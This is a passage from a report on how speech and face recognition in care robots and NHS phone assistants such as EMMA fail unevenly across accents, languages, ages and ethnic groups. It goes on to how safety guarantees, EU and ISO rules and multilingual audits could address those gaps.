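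It is also debatable whether a robot should copy local preferences at all. Few people would want it to treat the chief executive before the homeless patient just because a survey found that local people respect status. Ng and Kasneci agree that their data describe people's preferences, not how a robot should behave. A low τ is therefore not in itself a safety failure.

The differences between models are harder to defend. In the English status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 90%. The models also treated age inconsistently. In Chinese, they usually helped the distressed child before the grandparent, but usually gave an appointment about welfare payments to an older adult before a younger one, which may be reasonable because the older adult had chronic needs. The audit deliberately used situations in which both people faced comparable harm, so it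 can't show whether a model would still favour the younger or higher-status person when the other was in much greater pain.

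## Surveys and case reports from systems in use

Surveys, single cases and field deployments, in which researchers put a robot in a public place, provide evidence of what people do when a machine they depend on fails to understand them. Laboratory tests can't show this. Nearly all of the evidence concerns speech, and none of the machines was holding or moving a person.

### EMMA in South Yorkshire

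A voice assistant called EMMA answers the phone when patients of some English general practices ring for an appointment. It asks why they are calling, takes their details and sends a written request to the staff, who decide what to do. According to NDTV, EMMA answers calls for about one million patients. In August 2026 Healthwatch Rotherham, the local patients' watchdog, made public a series of complaints that EMMA could not understand Yorkshire accents.

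These complaints amount to an informal survey. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) describes how the watchdog met community groups, focusing on people who struggle with digital services. The watchdog's manager, Kym Gleeson, said that accents vary a lot within South Yorkshire and that the software can't always identify what callers want, but that EMMA had sped up call handling overall. The published findings include no count of patients or calls, and people who struggle with technology are more likely than others to have had trouble with EMMA.

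The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman whose stroke had left her with fragmented speech and a weakened right side. EMMA, her surgery's AI receptionist, asked her not to use the speakerphone, but she needed it because she could hold the handset with only one hand. After several failed attempts to book an appointment, she moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system. Her speech and the sound quality may both have contributed to the failures, but testing the speech recogniser on clean recordings would have covered only her speech.

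The broadest account is Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), an informal survey of patients, practice managers and reception staff across South Yorkshire about EMMA and similar systems. Every problem it lists came from more than one person and more than one surgery, but it gives no totals. Healthwatch Doncaster acknowledges that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong.

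The most common complaint was that the software had trouble with accents. It failed to recognize one patient's answers in four calls. When the software can't make out a word, it may ask the caller to spell it, then to spell it again using the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). This reduces the risk of recording the wrong medicine, but people with strong accents or with names that are uncommon in English do most of the extra work.

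One patient in the survey, who was in serious pain, had tried an app that offered her an appointment a week later, so she rang the surgery to be seen that day. The phone system kept repeating itself and could not understand her, and she ended up in tears. After she explained her symptoms, she was told to go to an accident and emergency department. She hung up, but the surgery's figures counted the call as answered. The advice may have been sound, and the software may eventually have picked up some of her symptoms. It is unclear whether her accent, her distress or something else caused the trouble.

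### Replies from the supplier and the practices

QuantumLoopAI, which makes EMMA, replied that it had trained the system on a wide range of accents and dialects. It said that EMMA supports 17 languages besides English, transfers a call to reception when it can't understand the caller, and lets anyone ask for a member of staff at any time. The company also said that more than 90% of callers had noticed an improvement in service.

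The transfer rule works only if the software detects that it has misunderstood the caller. Callers who ask for a person are refusing to be served by a machine, but that request has to pass through the same speech recogniser that is failing them. Healthwatch Doncaster found that each surgery can set how many times callers must ask before they reach a person, and some clinicians argue that once should be enough.

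The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whom the company asked. If it asked people at the end of completed calls, it left out those who had hung up. Even if the figure is accurate, 5% of callers could have had an accent that EMMA never understood while more than 90% of all callers were satisfied.

Practices' experiences varied widely. At one, EMMA is working well. At another, patients who could not use it began queuing outside before 8 a.m. and took the same-day appointments, leaving none for people who had waited on the phone. Patients became more aggressive towards the receptionists, and the practice eventually switched EMMA off. A practice in Sheffield also abandoned its system. A practice manager in Barnsley wanted to stop early on, when the local accent was causing real problems, but after six months she said she would make the same choice again.

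Healthwatch Doncaster attributes the difference mainly to whether someone at the surgery reads the transcripts, reports mistakes and checks that the supplier has corrected them. The number of practices that drop a system is therefore a poor measure of how well it handles accents. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, Cellan-Jones reports another single case, a West London practice that gave EMMA two months' notice because it was not up to the job. That reason could cover many faults besides trouble with accents.

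Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a person. This protects the people on the list however badly the recogniser performs, but hardly any patients know the list exists. Some surgeries accept requests to join it only by email or online form.

### A caller who needed Urdu

Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did* (2026), a monthly summary of public feedback, describes one case involving a woman who speaks Urdu and no English. EMMA did not switch languages, and the woman could not reach a receptionist. When her spouse tried, EMMA acknowledged that the caller spoke Urdu and found English difficult, but said it could currently speak only English.

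QuantumLoopAI's statement does not name the 17 languages, so Urdu may not be among them. Even if it is, the practice may not have switched it on, since Healthwatch Doncaster lists language among the settings a surgery controls. At one surgery, nobody was aware that the language function had ever been used. Buyers can't assume that a language a product supports will be available to the people who need it.

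Unlike in the accent complaints, the software here identified the problem correctly but had no useful response. Better speech recognition would not have helped this caller, but automatically passing the call to a person who could arrange an interpreter might have. The commercial voice systems that detected fear in a caller's voice and approved the transfer anyway failed in a similar way.

### What complaints can establish

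The reports from South Yorkshire are good evidence that these failures happen and that they lead patients to travel to the surgery while ill, change doctors or go without care. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one patient who hung up and did not try to book an appointment. Older people may have the fewest alternatives. In a survey of 926 older people reported by Eastern Eye, more than two-thirds preferred to book by phone, and only one in ten of those over 75 booked online.

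The reports can't show how often EMMA fails, which would require the number of calls as well as the number of complaints. They also can't show how much worse it performs for Yorkshire accents than for others, because nobody compared callers with different accents making the same request. Laboratory tests have found large gaps between accents, which makes the complaints plausible, but those tests did not include EMMA.

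A fair judgement of EMMA also depends on what it replaced. At the surgery where it is working well, patients' most common complaint had been that they could not get through on the phone. Syrian refugees in Glasgow, interviewed for a thesis on support robots, also described trouble with ordinary phone lines. One had to ask an English-speaking friend to book appointments, and another said the surgery provided no interpreter. An assistant that spoke good Arabic could serve these callers better than a receptionist who spoke only English.

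### Robots at a university and a refugee service

The thesis *Deploying Social Robots for Multilingual Accessibility* (Ashkenazi, 2026) includes two field deployments of Furhat, a robot head that talks with visitors. At the University of Glasgow's student centre, it answered questions about campus directions, local tax, financial aid and official documents. At a multicultural centre where a charity helps refugees and asylum seekers, it told visitors about libraries and places to get free or cheap food.

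| | Student centre | Refugee service |
|---|---|---|
| Languages offered | English, Mandarin, Arabic | English, Arabic |
| Length of deployment | 8 days over two academic years | 3 days |
| Users who rated the robot | 124 | 14, of whom 5 used Arabic |
| Users who chose the happy face | 80% | 71% |
| Users who completed the longer questionnaire | 32 | 7 |
| Language problems | An Egyptian Arabic speaker thought the robot struggled with their accent; a second attempt worked | An Arabic-speaking volunteer disliked its use of Modern Standard Arabic and did not use it |
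| Other problems | Some students left partway through to talk to the researcher | Lost internet connections sometimes ended conversations |

Modern Standard Arabic is the formal variety used in writing and broadcasting, while people speak regional dialects at home. So a robot that offers "Arabic" may not offer the dialect a frightened person would use. The volunteer also disliked robots in general, so dialect may not have been the only reason for staying away.

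Ashkenazi measured satisfaction in both deployments but not the share of requests that the robot understood, so the ratings can't show how well it recognised speech. Because users gave their ratings at the end, the ratings exclude the volunteer and probably most of the students who left early. Only one of the 32 students who completed the questionnaire was a native Arabic speaker.

An earlier laboratory study with 60 students measured success by whether the robot gave the right information. It found no significant difference between English and the students' own languages, Mandarin and Arabic. But when students could choose the language, one switched to English because the robot understood it much more easily. If Arabic speakers do this, logs will contain fewer failures in Arabic because fewer people are speaking it to the robot.

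Staff may also be unable to notice failures in a language they don't speak. Before the student deployment, one support officer asked how she would know what the robot was saying in Mandarin or Arabic. A nurse supervising a care robot would have the same problem if it misunderstood a patient whose language the nurse didn't speak.

In another field deployment, researchers put an autonomous barista robot on an international student campus for five days. *Challenges of a Real-World HRI Study with Non-Native English Speakers* (2020) names speech recognition failures due to foreign accents as the most important of several challenges. It also reports that personalising the robot for each customer could overcome a bad experience. Customers may therefore be content with a robot that often mishears them, so their satisfaction is a poor substitute for a count of recognition errors.

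### Records from clinics and care homes

Doctors can catch some errors when they read the software's notes. The BBC's *How AI is transforming work for Bee Lady doctors* describes one case in Hull, where an AI note-taker turned "Hull Royal Infirmary" into "Hull oil and firmly". Anyone who knows the hospital would notice this mistake, but a transcript that turns "no" into "now" could look normal.

Incident records may miss many such errors. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England found AI note-takers getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. Twenty-seven of these products are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device. Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the device regulator, but the makers of these products may not have to. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a product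 is safe.

Few published studies have tested pain detectors in real conditions. The nursing-home evaluation in Saskatchewan could help fill this gap, but an overall accuracy figure would not show whether the model works equally well for every group of residents. The records would also need to distinguish "no pain" from "no face found". If the software stores both as zero, every resident whose face it can't locate will appear to be in no pain.

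### Why logs understate the problem

A log contains what the software recognised, so a harm signal that it missed is not logged as one. If a phone assistant takes one call from each of 1,000 people, and 100 of them are in pain, the log will not identify the callers whose pain the assistant missed.

| | Local accent | Other accents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Callers in pain | 20 | 80 | 100 |
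| Callers recorded as in pain | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| Callers whose pain the assistant missed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The log contains only the first and third rows. If staff check all 82 recorded cases, they will find every one correct. They may also conclude that people with the local accent are in pain less often (5% against 9%), although the real rate is the same in both groups. To find the 18 missed cases, someone would have to listen to calls that the assistant recorded as ordinary.

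The problem is harder to see when people stop calling. Suppose the ten callers with the local accent whose pain went unrecognised never ring again, and everyone else calls the next month with the same complaint and the same result. The assistant now recognises 82 of 90 callers in pain. Its recall has risen from 82% to 91% overall and from 50% to 100% for the local accent, even though the software has not changed and the ten people who stopped calling have lost access to their doctor.

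Healthwatch Doncaster found the same mechanism among real callers, although they behave less neatly. Patients who changed surgery did not appear in the complaints figures of the surgery they had left, and almost no surgery counted the people who gave up. A person being lifted by a robot can't hang up, but the record could still be misleading. If the robot misses "dói-me o ombro" ("my shoulder hurts") and finishes the lift, its log will probably show a successful transfer.

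Outside figures could reveal some of these missing people. Re-engage's *Why digital-first GP access risks excluding older people* (2026) calls for national data on digital and non-digital access to GPs, broken down by age, gender, disability and ethnicity. A fall in contacts from one group would justify investigation but would not show whether speech recognition was the cause. The proposed breakdown also leaves out first language and accent, the differences behind most of the complaints about EMMA.

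## What unequal recognition does to a safety guarantee

A manufacturer can meet a safety guarantee on average while one group of users faces a far higher chance of injury.

### A promise to every group

A safety guarantee is a bound on the chance of harm under stated conditions. A manufacturer might promise that fewer than one lift in 10,000 will injure anyone, as long as the robot works indoors, lifts adults under 80 kg and moves no faster than 25 centimetres per second. In symbols:

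P(harm | conditions) ≤ ε

P is the probability of harm when the conditions hold, and ε is the promised limit, here 0.0001. An equitable guarantee applies the limit to each group of users separately:

P(harm | conditions, group g) ≤ ε, for every group g

Groups may still face different risks, but none may exceed the limit. Worst-group performance therefore decides whether the promise holds.

Suppose a robot detects 98% of harm signals from 90% of its users and 68% from the other 10%. If everyone shows harm signals equally often, overall recall is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95%. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a miss rate of 5%, but for one user in ten it is 32%. Of 1,000 harm signals, the robot misses 18 from the larger group and 32 from the smaller one, so a tenth of the users account for almost two-thirds of the misses.

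The average also depends on who the users are. In a care home where four in ten residents belong to the worse-served group, the same robot's recall is 86%. A developer who works to improve the average has little reason to close the gap. When the smaller group makes up one in ten users, raising recall from 98% to 99% for the larger group improves the average as much as raising it from 68% to 77% for the smaller one.

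### Errors along the chain

A robot that looks for pain in faces must first find the face, so its overall recall is a product:

overall recall = share of faces found × share of pain detected in those faces

In the SynPain test, FaceReader located 96.4% of the White faces showing pain and 70.1% of the Black ones. If a pain detector then recognized pain in 80% of the located faces in each group, overall recall would be 77% for White people and 56% for Black people. These recall figures are only illustrative, because the 80% is invented and the faces were computer-generated. The hypothetical detector is equally accurate for both groups, so testing it alone would not reveal the gap.

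The product is exact only if engineers measure each stage on the cases that got through the stage before. Component tests usually use separate data. If the faces the software misses are also the hardest to read, the detector will do better on the remaining faces than it did in testing, and the true figure will be higher than the product.

Adding a second source of information, such as voice, reduces misses for everyone but can widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose a voice detector catches 90% of complaints from the first group and 50% from the second, whose language it handles badly. If its errors are unrelated to the face reader's, both systems miss the same complaint 2% of the time in the first group and 22% in the second. The second group's miss rate goes from about twice the first group's with the face reader alone to about ten times with both systems.

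### The price of a lower threshold

Engineers can raise a detector's recall for a group whose distress it often misses by lowering the score at which the robot stops. But harmful moments are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. In 100,000 moments, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

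The table adds a group for which the detector works less well. Its figures are based on the assumption that the scores for harmful and harmless moments follow bell curves of equal width.

| In 100,000 moments, 100 of them harmful | Well-served group | Badly served group, same false alarm rate | Badly served group, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 68% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 20% |
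| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 | 19,980 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

If each moment lasts five seconds, a two-minute transfer contains 24 of them. A person in the well-served group would have about one needless stop per transfer, while a person in the other group would have nearly five for the same protection. Every stop keeps the person in the robot's arms for longer, and staff may switch off a feature that interrupts so often. A buyer could easily overlook the cause because the detector's AUROC would be high for both groups, at 0.98 for the first and 0.93 for the second.

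Existing pain detectors may be much further from a usable balance between missed pain and false alarms. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the pain model tested on SynPain would reach 90% recall only if it also raised an alarm for about 66% of harmless pictures of young people and 75% of those of old people. A robot that compared many video frames might do better than this single-picture estimate, but lowering the threshold alone could not make such a detector practical.

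### Equal error rates

A regulator or buyer could require the same recall and the same false alarm rate for every group, a condition that machine-learning researchers call equalised odds. This rule can prevent a manufacturer from hiding one group's poor results in an average, or from protecting one group by having the robot constantly interrupt its members.

However, a robot that detects 68% of harm signals from every group would satisfy the rule. If developers can't improve detection for the badly served group in the table, they can comply only by making detection worse for the other group, which helps nobody.

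Equal error rates also don't produce equal risks. In a simple model, the chance of injury in a lift is:

chance that the lift starts to hurt × miss rate × chance that a missed signal leads to injury

Suppose a robot that lifts people starts to hurt them in 1% of lifts if they are younger and 5% if they are older, and a missed pain signal leads to injury 20% of the time for the younger group and 40% for the older. If the robot recognizes 90% of pain signals in both groups (90% recall), it injures a younger person once in 5,000 lifts and an older person once in 500. It would need 99% recall for older people to make them as safe as younger people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury.

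### A minimum recall for every group

Requiring a minimum recall for every group, such as 90%, rules out robots that perform equally badly for everyone. It also lets developers improve results for one group without waiting for the others. Of the rules about recognition, this one comes closest to an equitable guarantee, especially if the minimum is based on a tolerable chance of injury, which may require more than 90% for frail users.

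The main objection is that a robot can meet any minimum by stopping all the time. The badly served group in the table meets a 90% minimum only with a 20% false alarm rate. The rule therefore also needs a maximum false alarm rate, and a detector that can't meet both limits for a group isn't ready for use with that group.

Someone must also decide which groups the minimum applies to. A detector could meet it for old people as a whole and for East Asian people as a whole, yet fall short for old East Asian people, the combination on which the SynPain pain model did worst.

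### Use only in validated languages

A manufacturer can instead limit its safety guarantee to the languages in which it has tested the robot. This is honest and quick, and it is clearly right for a control model that performs no better with Arabic instructions than with no instructions at all. It also gives manufacturers a commercial reason to test in more languages.

A safety guarantee that covers only some languages may exclude the people who most need help, like the Urdu speaker who could not get past her surgery's phone assistant. Restricting the robot protects them only if a human carer takes over. Naming a language can also overstate what the guarantee covers, since Whisper performs very differently on Syrian and Moroccan Arabic. A resident who chats in English may also cry out in Portuguese when her shoulder hurts.

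A label listing the validated languages doesn't necessarily end the manufacturer's responsibility. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, including use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. A care home with one robot and residents who speak six languages will predictably use it with everyone. A robot could reduce this problem by checking the resident's language before a lift and calling a carer if it hasn't been validated for that language.

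### Safety that does not depend on recognition

Force limits, speed limits and stop buttons don't require the robot to understand anyone. They also fit the Machinery Regulation's order of priorities, which requires manufacturers to first remove or minimise hazards through design, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about any remaining risks.

Limits on a robot's force and speed can help a group whose signals it often misses, even if recognition never improves. Suppose one lift in 100 starts to hurt, the robot misses 2% of the resulting signals in one group and 32% in another, and half of the missed signals lead to injury. The robot would injure one person per 10,000 lifts in the first group and 16 in the second. If the limits made injury a tenth as likely, those figures would fall to 0.1 and 1.6. The second group would still face 16 times the risk, but would suffer about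 14 fewer injuries per 10,000 lifts.

Engineers can also make these safeguards far more reliable than a pain detector. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for safety controls, grades them by how often they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common target for robots, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. A detector with 95% recall misses one harm signal in 20. The two figures use different units, but they show why few safety engineers would rely on recognition alone.

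Setting a force limit means choosing whom to protect. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014), the standard for personal care robots, warns that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published. For industrial robots, the specification ISO/TS 15066 based its limits for each part of the body on the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults, so those limits may be too high for frail users.

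A lifting robot can't keep all its forces low. It takes about 490 newtons to hold up a 50 kg person, more than 30 times the 15 newtons at which one of the touch-sensitive robots described earlier backs away. Designers can spread the load over a larger area, but a robot can still hurt a stiff joint by bending it to the wrong angle with very little force.

Speed limits give every other safeguard more time, but a slower lift also keeps a frightened person in the air for longer.

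### Fear, unwanted care and buttons out of reach

A robot can frighten someone without touching them, by leaning over the bed. It can also wash, feed or undress a person gently but against their will. Force and speed limits would detect neither problem, because the robot is moving as its designers intended. Physical safeguards therefore reduce the need to recognise pain more than the need to recognise fear or refusal, and people's responses depend most on language and culture when they are afraid or refusing.

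A stop button gives people who can use it a good way to refuse. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger one, and the button's red and yellow colouring does not depend on language. But a person whose arms the robot is holding may not be able to reach the button. Someone with paralysis may not be able to press it, and an infant or a person with advanced dementia may not know what it is for.

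The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements, which during a lift could mean lowering the person. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards and may not replace them.

A hold-to-run switch avoids some of these problems by letting the robot move only while someone keeps pressing it. The person can stop the robot by letting go, without having to express a refusal. Some industrial versions also stop if the user clenches the switch in alarm. A carer can hold the switch for someone who can't, although the robot then saves less labour than intended.

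Users differ in physical strength as well as in speech. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 13482, defines a low-power wearable robot as one that the user can overpower. A powered suit that a 30-year-old can easily resist might trap a frail 84-year-old.

The most defensible design therefore uses physical limits to make every mistake less harmful, and recognition to detect the fear, refusal and joint pain that those limits don't address. Recognition needs a minimum recall and a maximum false alarm rate for each group, and a human carer is needed wherever the robot can't meet them.

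### Language and group rules in current standards

BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to the 2014 care-robot standard, explains that ISO standards are voluntary. A court may still use one as a benchmark after an accident. The EU regulations are binding, but several parts do not apply yet. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

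| Rule | Status | Language | Age and other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, care and service robots | 2014 edition; ISO listed the revision as a final draft in June 2026 | Labels and instructions in the language of the country of sale (2014 edition) | Draft revision: manufacturers must consider whether certain body measurements and movement data suit older people and children |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Revised in 2025 | No minimum for speech recognition | Force limits by body part, not by age |
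| ISO 13850, emergency stops | 2015 edition | Relies on colour and shape instead of words | No separate limits for groups |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Information and warnings in a language that users easily understand, as each country determines | Controls must suit the foreseeable characteristics of operators |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No list of required languages | Data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used |

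The language rules for machines cover the information a machine gives people, but not the speech it must recognize. A robot sold in Ireland with perfect English warnings could meet these rules even if it recognized no complaints made in Portuguese.

One clause of the Machinery Regulation comes closer. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines with self-evolving behaviour to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", and the clause gives words, gestures and facial expressions as examples. Grammatically, these seem to describe how the machine responds, not which signals it must recognise. The clause also belongs to a section on reducing stress for the operator, a term that covers people who run, clean or repair the machine. A woman being lifted is more clearly an "exposed person" than an operator. A lawyer could argue that a robot that ignores her Portuguese isn't responding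 adequately, but the text sets no minimum recall that would settle the argument.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to address psychological stress, which could include fear, caused by interaction with a machine. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has headings for mental stress, physical contact and autonomous decisions. But it excludes medical devices and has no requirements for transporting people with service robots, so a robot that carries someone from bed to wheelchair could fall partly outside it, depending on how an authority classifies the robot.

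The industrial standard, ISO 10218, doesn't fill this gap. Its 2025 edition, the first major revision since 2011 (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025), absorbed the separate ISO/TS 15066 requirements for robots that work beside people, according to The Robot Report. But a care home doesn't fit the definition of an industrial environment in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), a working draft meant to cover both kinds of robot. The draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access.

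### Pain, fear and refusal under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats pain, fear and refusal differently. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes physical states such as pain. The definition therefore covers software that infers fear from a voice, but not software that infers pain. Software that infers refusal from a turned head might count, because refusal could be an intention, but software that finds the word "no" in a transcript probably doesn't.

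Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that slows down when a warehouse worker sounds afraid could rely on the safety exception. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as high-risk. Recital 44 raises doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures.

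Article 10 requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. It also requires developers to look for biases likely to affect health and safety, and to take steps to correct them. Article 13 requires instructions to describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

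These rules could reveal the 68% hidden by a 95% average, but they don't prohibit it. The Act sets no minimum recall and doesn't require equal accuracy across groups. The relevant groups depend on the intended use, which the provider defines, so a company that never mentions Portuguese speakers may not have to report on them.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the AI Act's requirements on representative data and accuracy but postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

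The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products that the Act's high-risk rules cover directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A fear detector that serves as a robot's safety component could fall under both the emotion recognition rules and the machinery rules, and lawyers may disagree about which take priority.

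In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade union officials, object that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until then. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

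EUROGIP replies, in effect, that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not abolish them, and that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. It concedes that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The delay also covers other regulated products, which have until August 2028 as well. The main uncertainty is whether the new text will keep the duty to use data representative of the people near the machine.

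The Machinery Regulation partly addresses the complaint about records. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the data are kept for a year. But the records are only for proving compliance when a national authority asks, so the regulation gives the forklift driver no right to see them.

A narrower definition of "safety component" could matter even more. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component, unless its failure creates a health or safety risk. If a robot depends on a pain detector to stop in time, the manufacturer can't escape the rules just by calling the detector a comfort feature. But if force limits prevent most injuries, the manufacturer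 could argue that a failed detector endangers nobody. Good physical safeguards might then remove the legal pressure to recognise fear and refusal equally well for all users.

The Omnibus makes it easier to look for such gaps by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Other providers, and organisations that use AI, such as care homes, may do the same under similar conditions, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

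## How to audit harm recognition across languages, ages and cultures

No law or standard sets a minimum recall for each group of users, so a manufacturer, care home or regulator that wants one has to test for it. To audit a robot, they would list the hazards, collect the ways people in each community express pain, fear and refusal, and obtain test material. They would then run that material through the whole robot, compare the results across groups, decide whether to release it, and keep checking it in use.

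The closest existing examples come from government institutes that test language models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to test the models' safeguards on matters such as violent crime and privacy. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote common instructions for judging the answers, and each institute judged the answers in the languages it knew. A robot audit could divide the work the same way, with one shared list of hazards and local experts for each language.

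The exercise used only text, and most of its results come from a single run. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* covers a later joint exercise, also without voices, faces or robots, that tested AI agents for information leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

### Hazards and correct responses

Auditors should decide what counts as a correct response before they see any results. For a robot that lifts and washes people, part of the list might look like this invented example:

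| Moment | Possible harm signal | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leans over the bed | The woman stiffens and turns her face away | Move back and ask |
| An arm slides under her shoulder | "Dói-me o ombro" ("my shoulder hurts") | Stop pushing and withdraw the arm |
| She is halfway to the wheelchair | A cry | Lower her gently |
| The robot offers to wash her | "Maybe later" | Do not start |

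Each response also needs a time limit, based on the robot's speed and how much farther it can safely move.

### Collecting signals in each community

Translating an English list of complaints is the cheapest way to cover a new language, but Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough. For Cantonese, machine translation kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily. Some prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to test. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poetry, which had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese evaluators were working.

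A translated list of complaints could include phrases that nobody uses and leave out common ones. Auditors should instead describe each hazard to people from the community and ask what they would say or do. For people who can't speak, carers and relatives can describe the signs they have learned to read. The institutes' results also suggest looking for indirect refusals. When the models declined a request in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi, they tended to avoid saying so directly, which the evaluators attributed to politeness. This is evidence about machine-written text, but the models presumably learned the habit from people.

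The list also needs harmless moments that resemble harm signals, such as laughter, a yawn or "no, carry on", so that auditors can measure the false alarm rate. Auditors should keep some of the phrases secret from the developer, who could otherwise pass the test by adding those phrases to the robot's list of commands, without making it any better at understanding other objections.

### Sources of test material

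Auditors have to combine sources with different weaknesses.

| Source | Realism | Ethical cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Doubtful, because they may exaggerate | Low | The same phrases in many languages |
| Consenting patients | High | Intrusion at a vulnerable moment; consent is difficult in dementia | Final check before release |
| Mild laboratory pain | Real, but brief and expected | Discomfort; unsuitable for frail people | Measuring delay, because the onset is known |
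| Synthetic faces and voices | Unknown | Very low | Searching many groups for weak points |

Even a large collection of acted speech may lack the emotions an audit needs. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes almost 42 hours of recordings by 200 professional actors. The assigned emotions were anger, happiness, sadness, frustration and neutral, so an auditor of a Thai-speaking robot would have to commission recordings of fear and pain. Human listeners recognised at most 77% of the emotions, even after the researchers filtered out unreliable labels.

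Recordings of patients are the most relevant evidence, but they are hard to obtain and share. Taati and colleagues explain that researchers often need a relative or guardian to consent for someone with dementia, and that ethics rules frequently forbid reusing the videos in later studies. An auditor who plans to retest a robot after every update should therefore ask at the start for permission to reuse recordings. Even with a guardian's consent, the auditor should turn the camera off if the patient seems to object to it.

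Synthetic faces avoid these problems, but their makers decide whom to leave out. For SynPain, Taati and colleagues instructed the image generator to exclude glasses, scarves, turbans and hands. This made the faces easier to compare, but a test based on them would not show whether a system recognizes pain in a man wearing a turban, or in an old woman who wears glasses and puts her hand to her face.

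Refusal is the easiest signal to record without asking people to act. A robot can offer volunteers a drink they dislike or a task they don't want to do, and record how they turn it down. Recordings of emergency calls capture fear more realistically than acting does, but they are private, and the callers are not responding to a machine.

### Separating language from speaker with bilingual recordings

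A detector may do better on English recordings than on Portuguese ones because of the speakers or microphones rather than the language, as in the 12-language fear test by Zhao and colleagues. Auditors can rule out those two causes by recording the same bilingual people in both languages, in the same room with the same equipment.

One difficulty remains. People might express pain more clearly in one of the languages, or the chosen phrases might be easier to recognise. Auditors can estimate this by giving the same recordings to a second judge, such as a panel of bilingual listeners, and calculating for each speaker:

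δ = (detector's recall in English − detector's recall in Portuguese) − (listeners' recall in English − listeners' recall in Portuguese)

Suppose the detector averages 90% and 70%, and the listeners average 95% and 90%. Then δ is 20 − 5, or 15 percentage points. The other five points of the detector's gap may reflect recordings that were harder for anyone to judge.

This design adapts one from *Ranking the Impact of Contextual Specialization in Neural Speech Enhancement* (Leer, Feldt and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that removes noise from speech. The study compared a model trained only on English with a multilingual one, using recordings of Finnish and German speakers talking in their own language and in English. The English-only model had a small extra advantage in English, which was statistically significant in nearly all comparisons. For one network, this advantage was 0.24 decibels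 with the Finnish speakers and 0.07 decibels with the German speakers. It may be smaller for the German speakers because German is more closely related to English.

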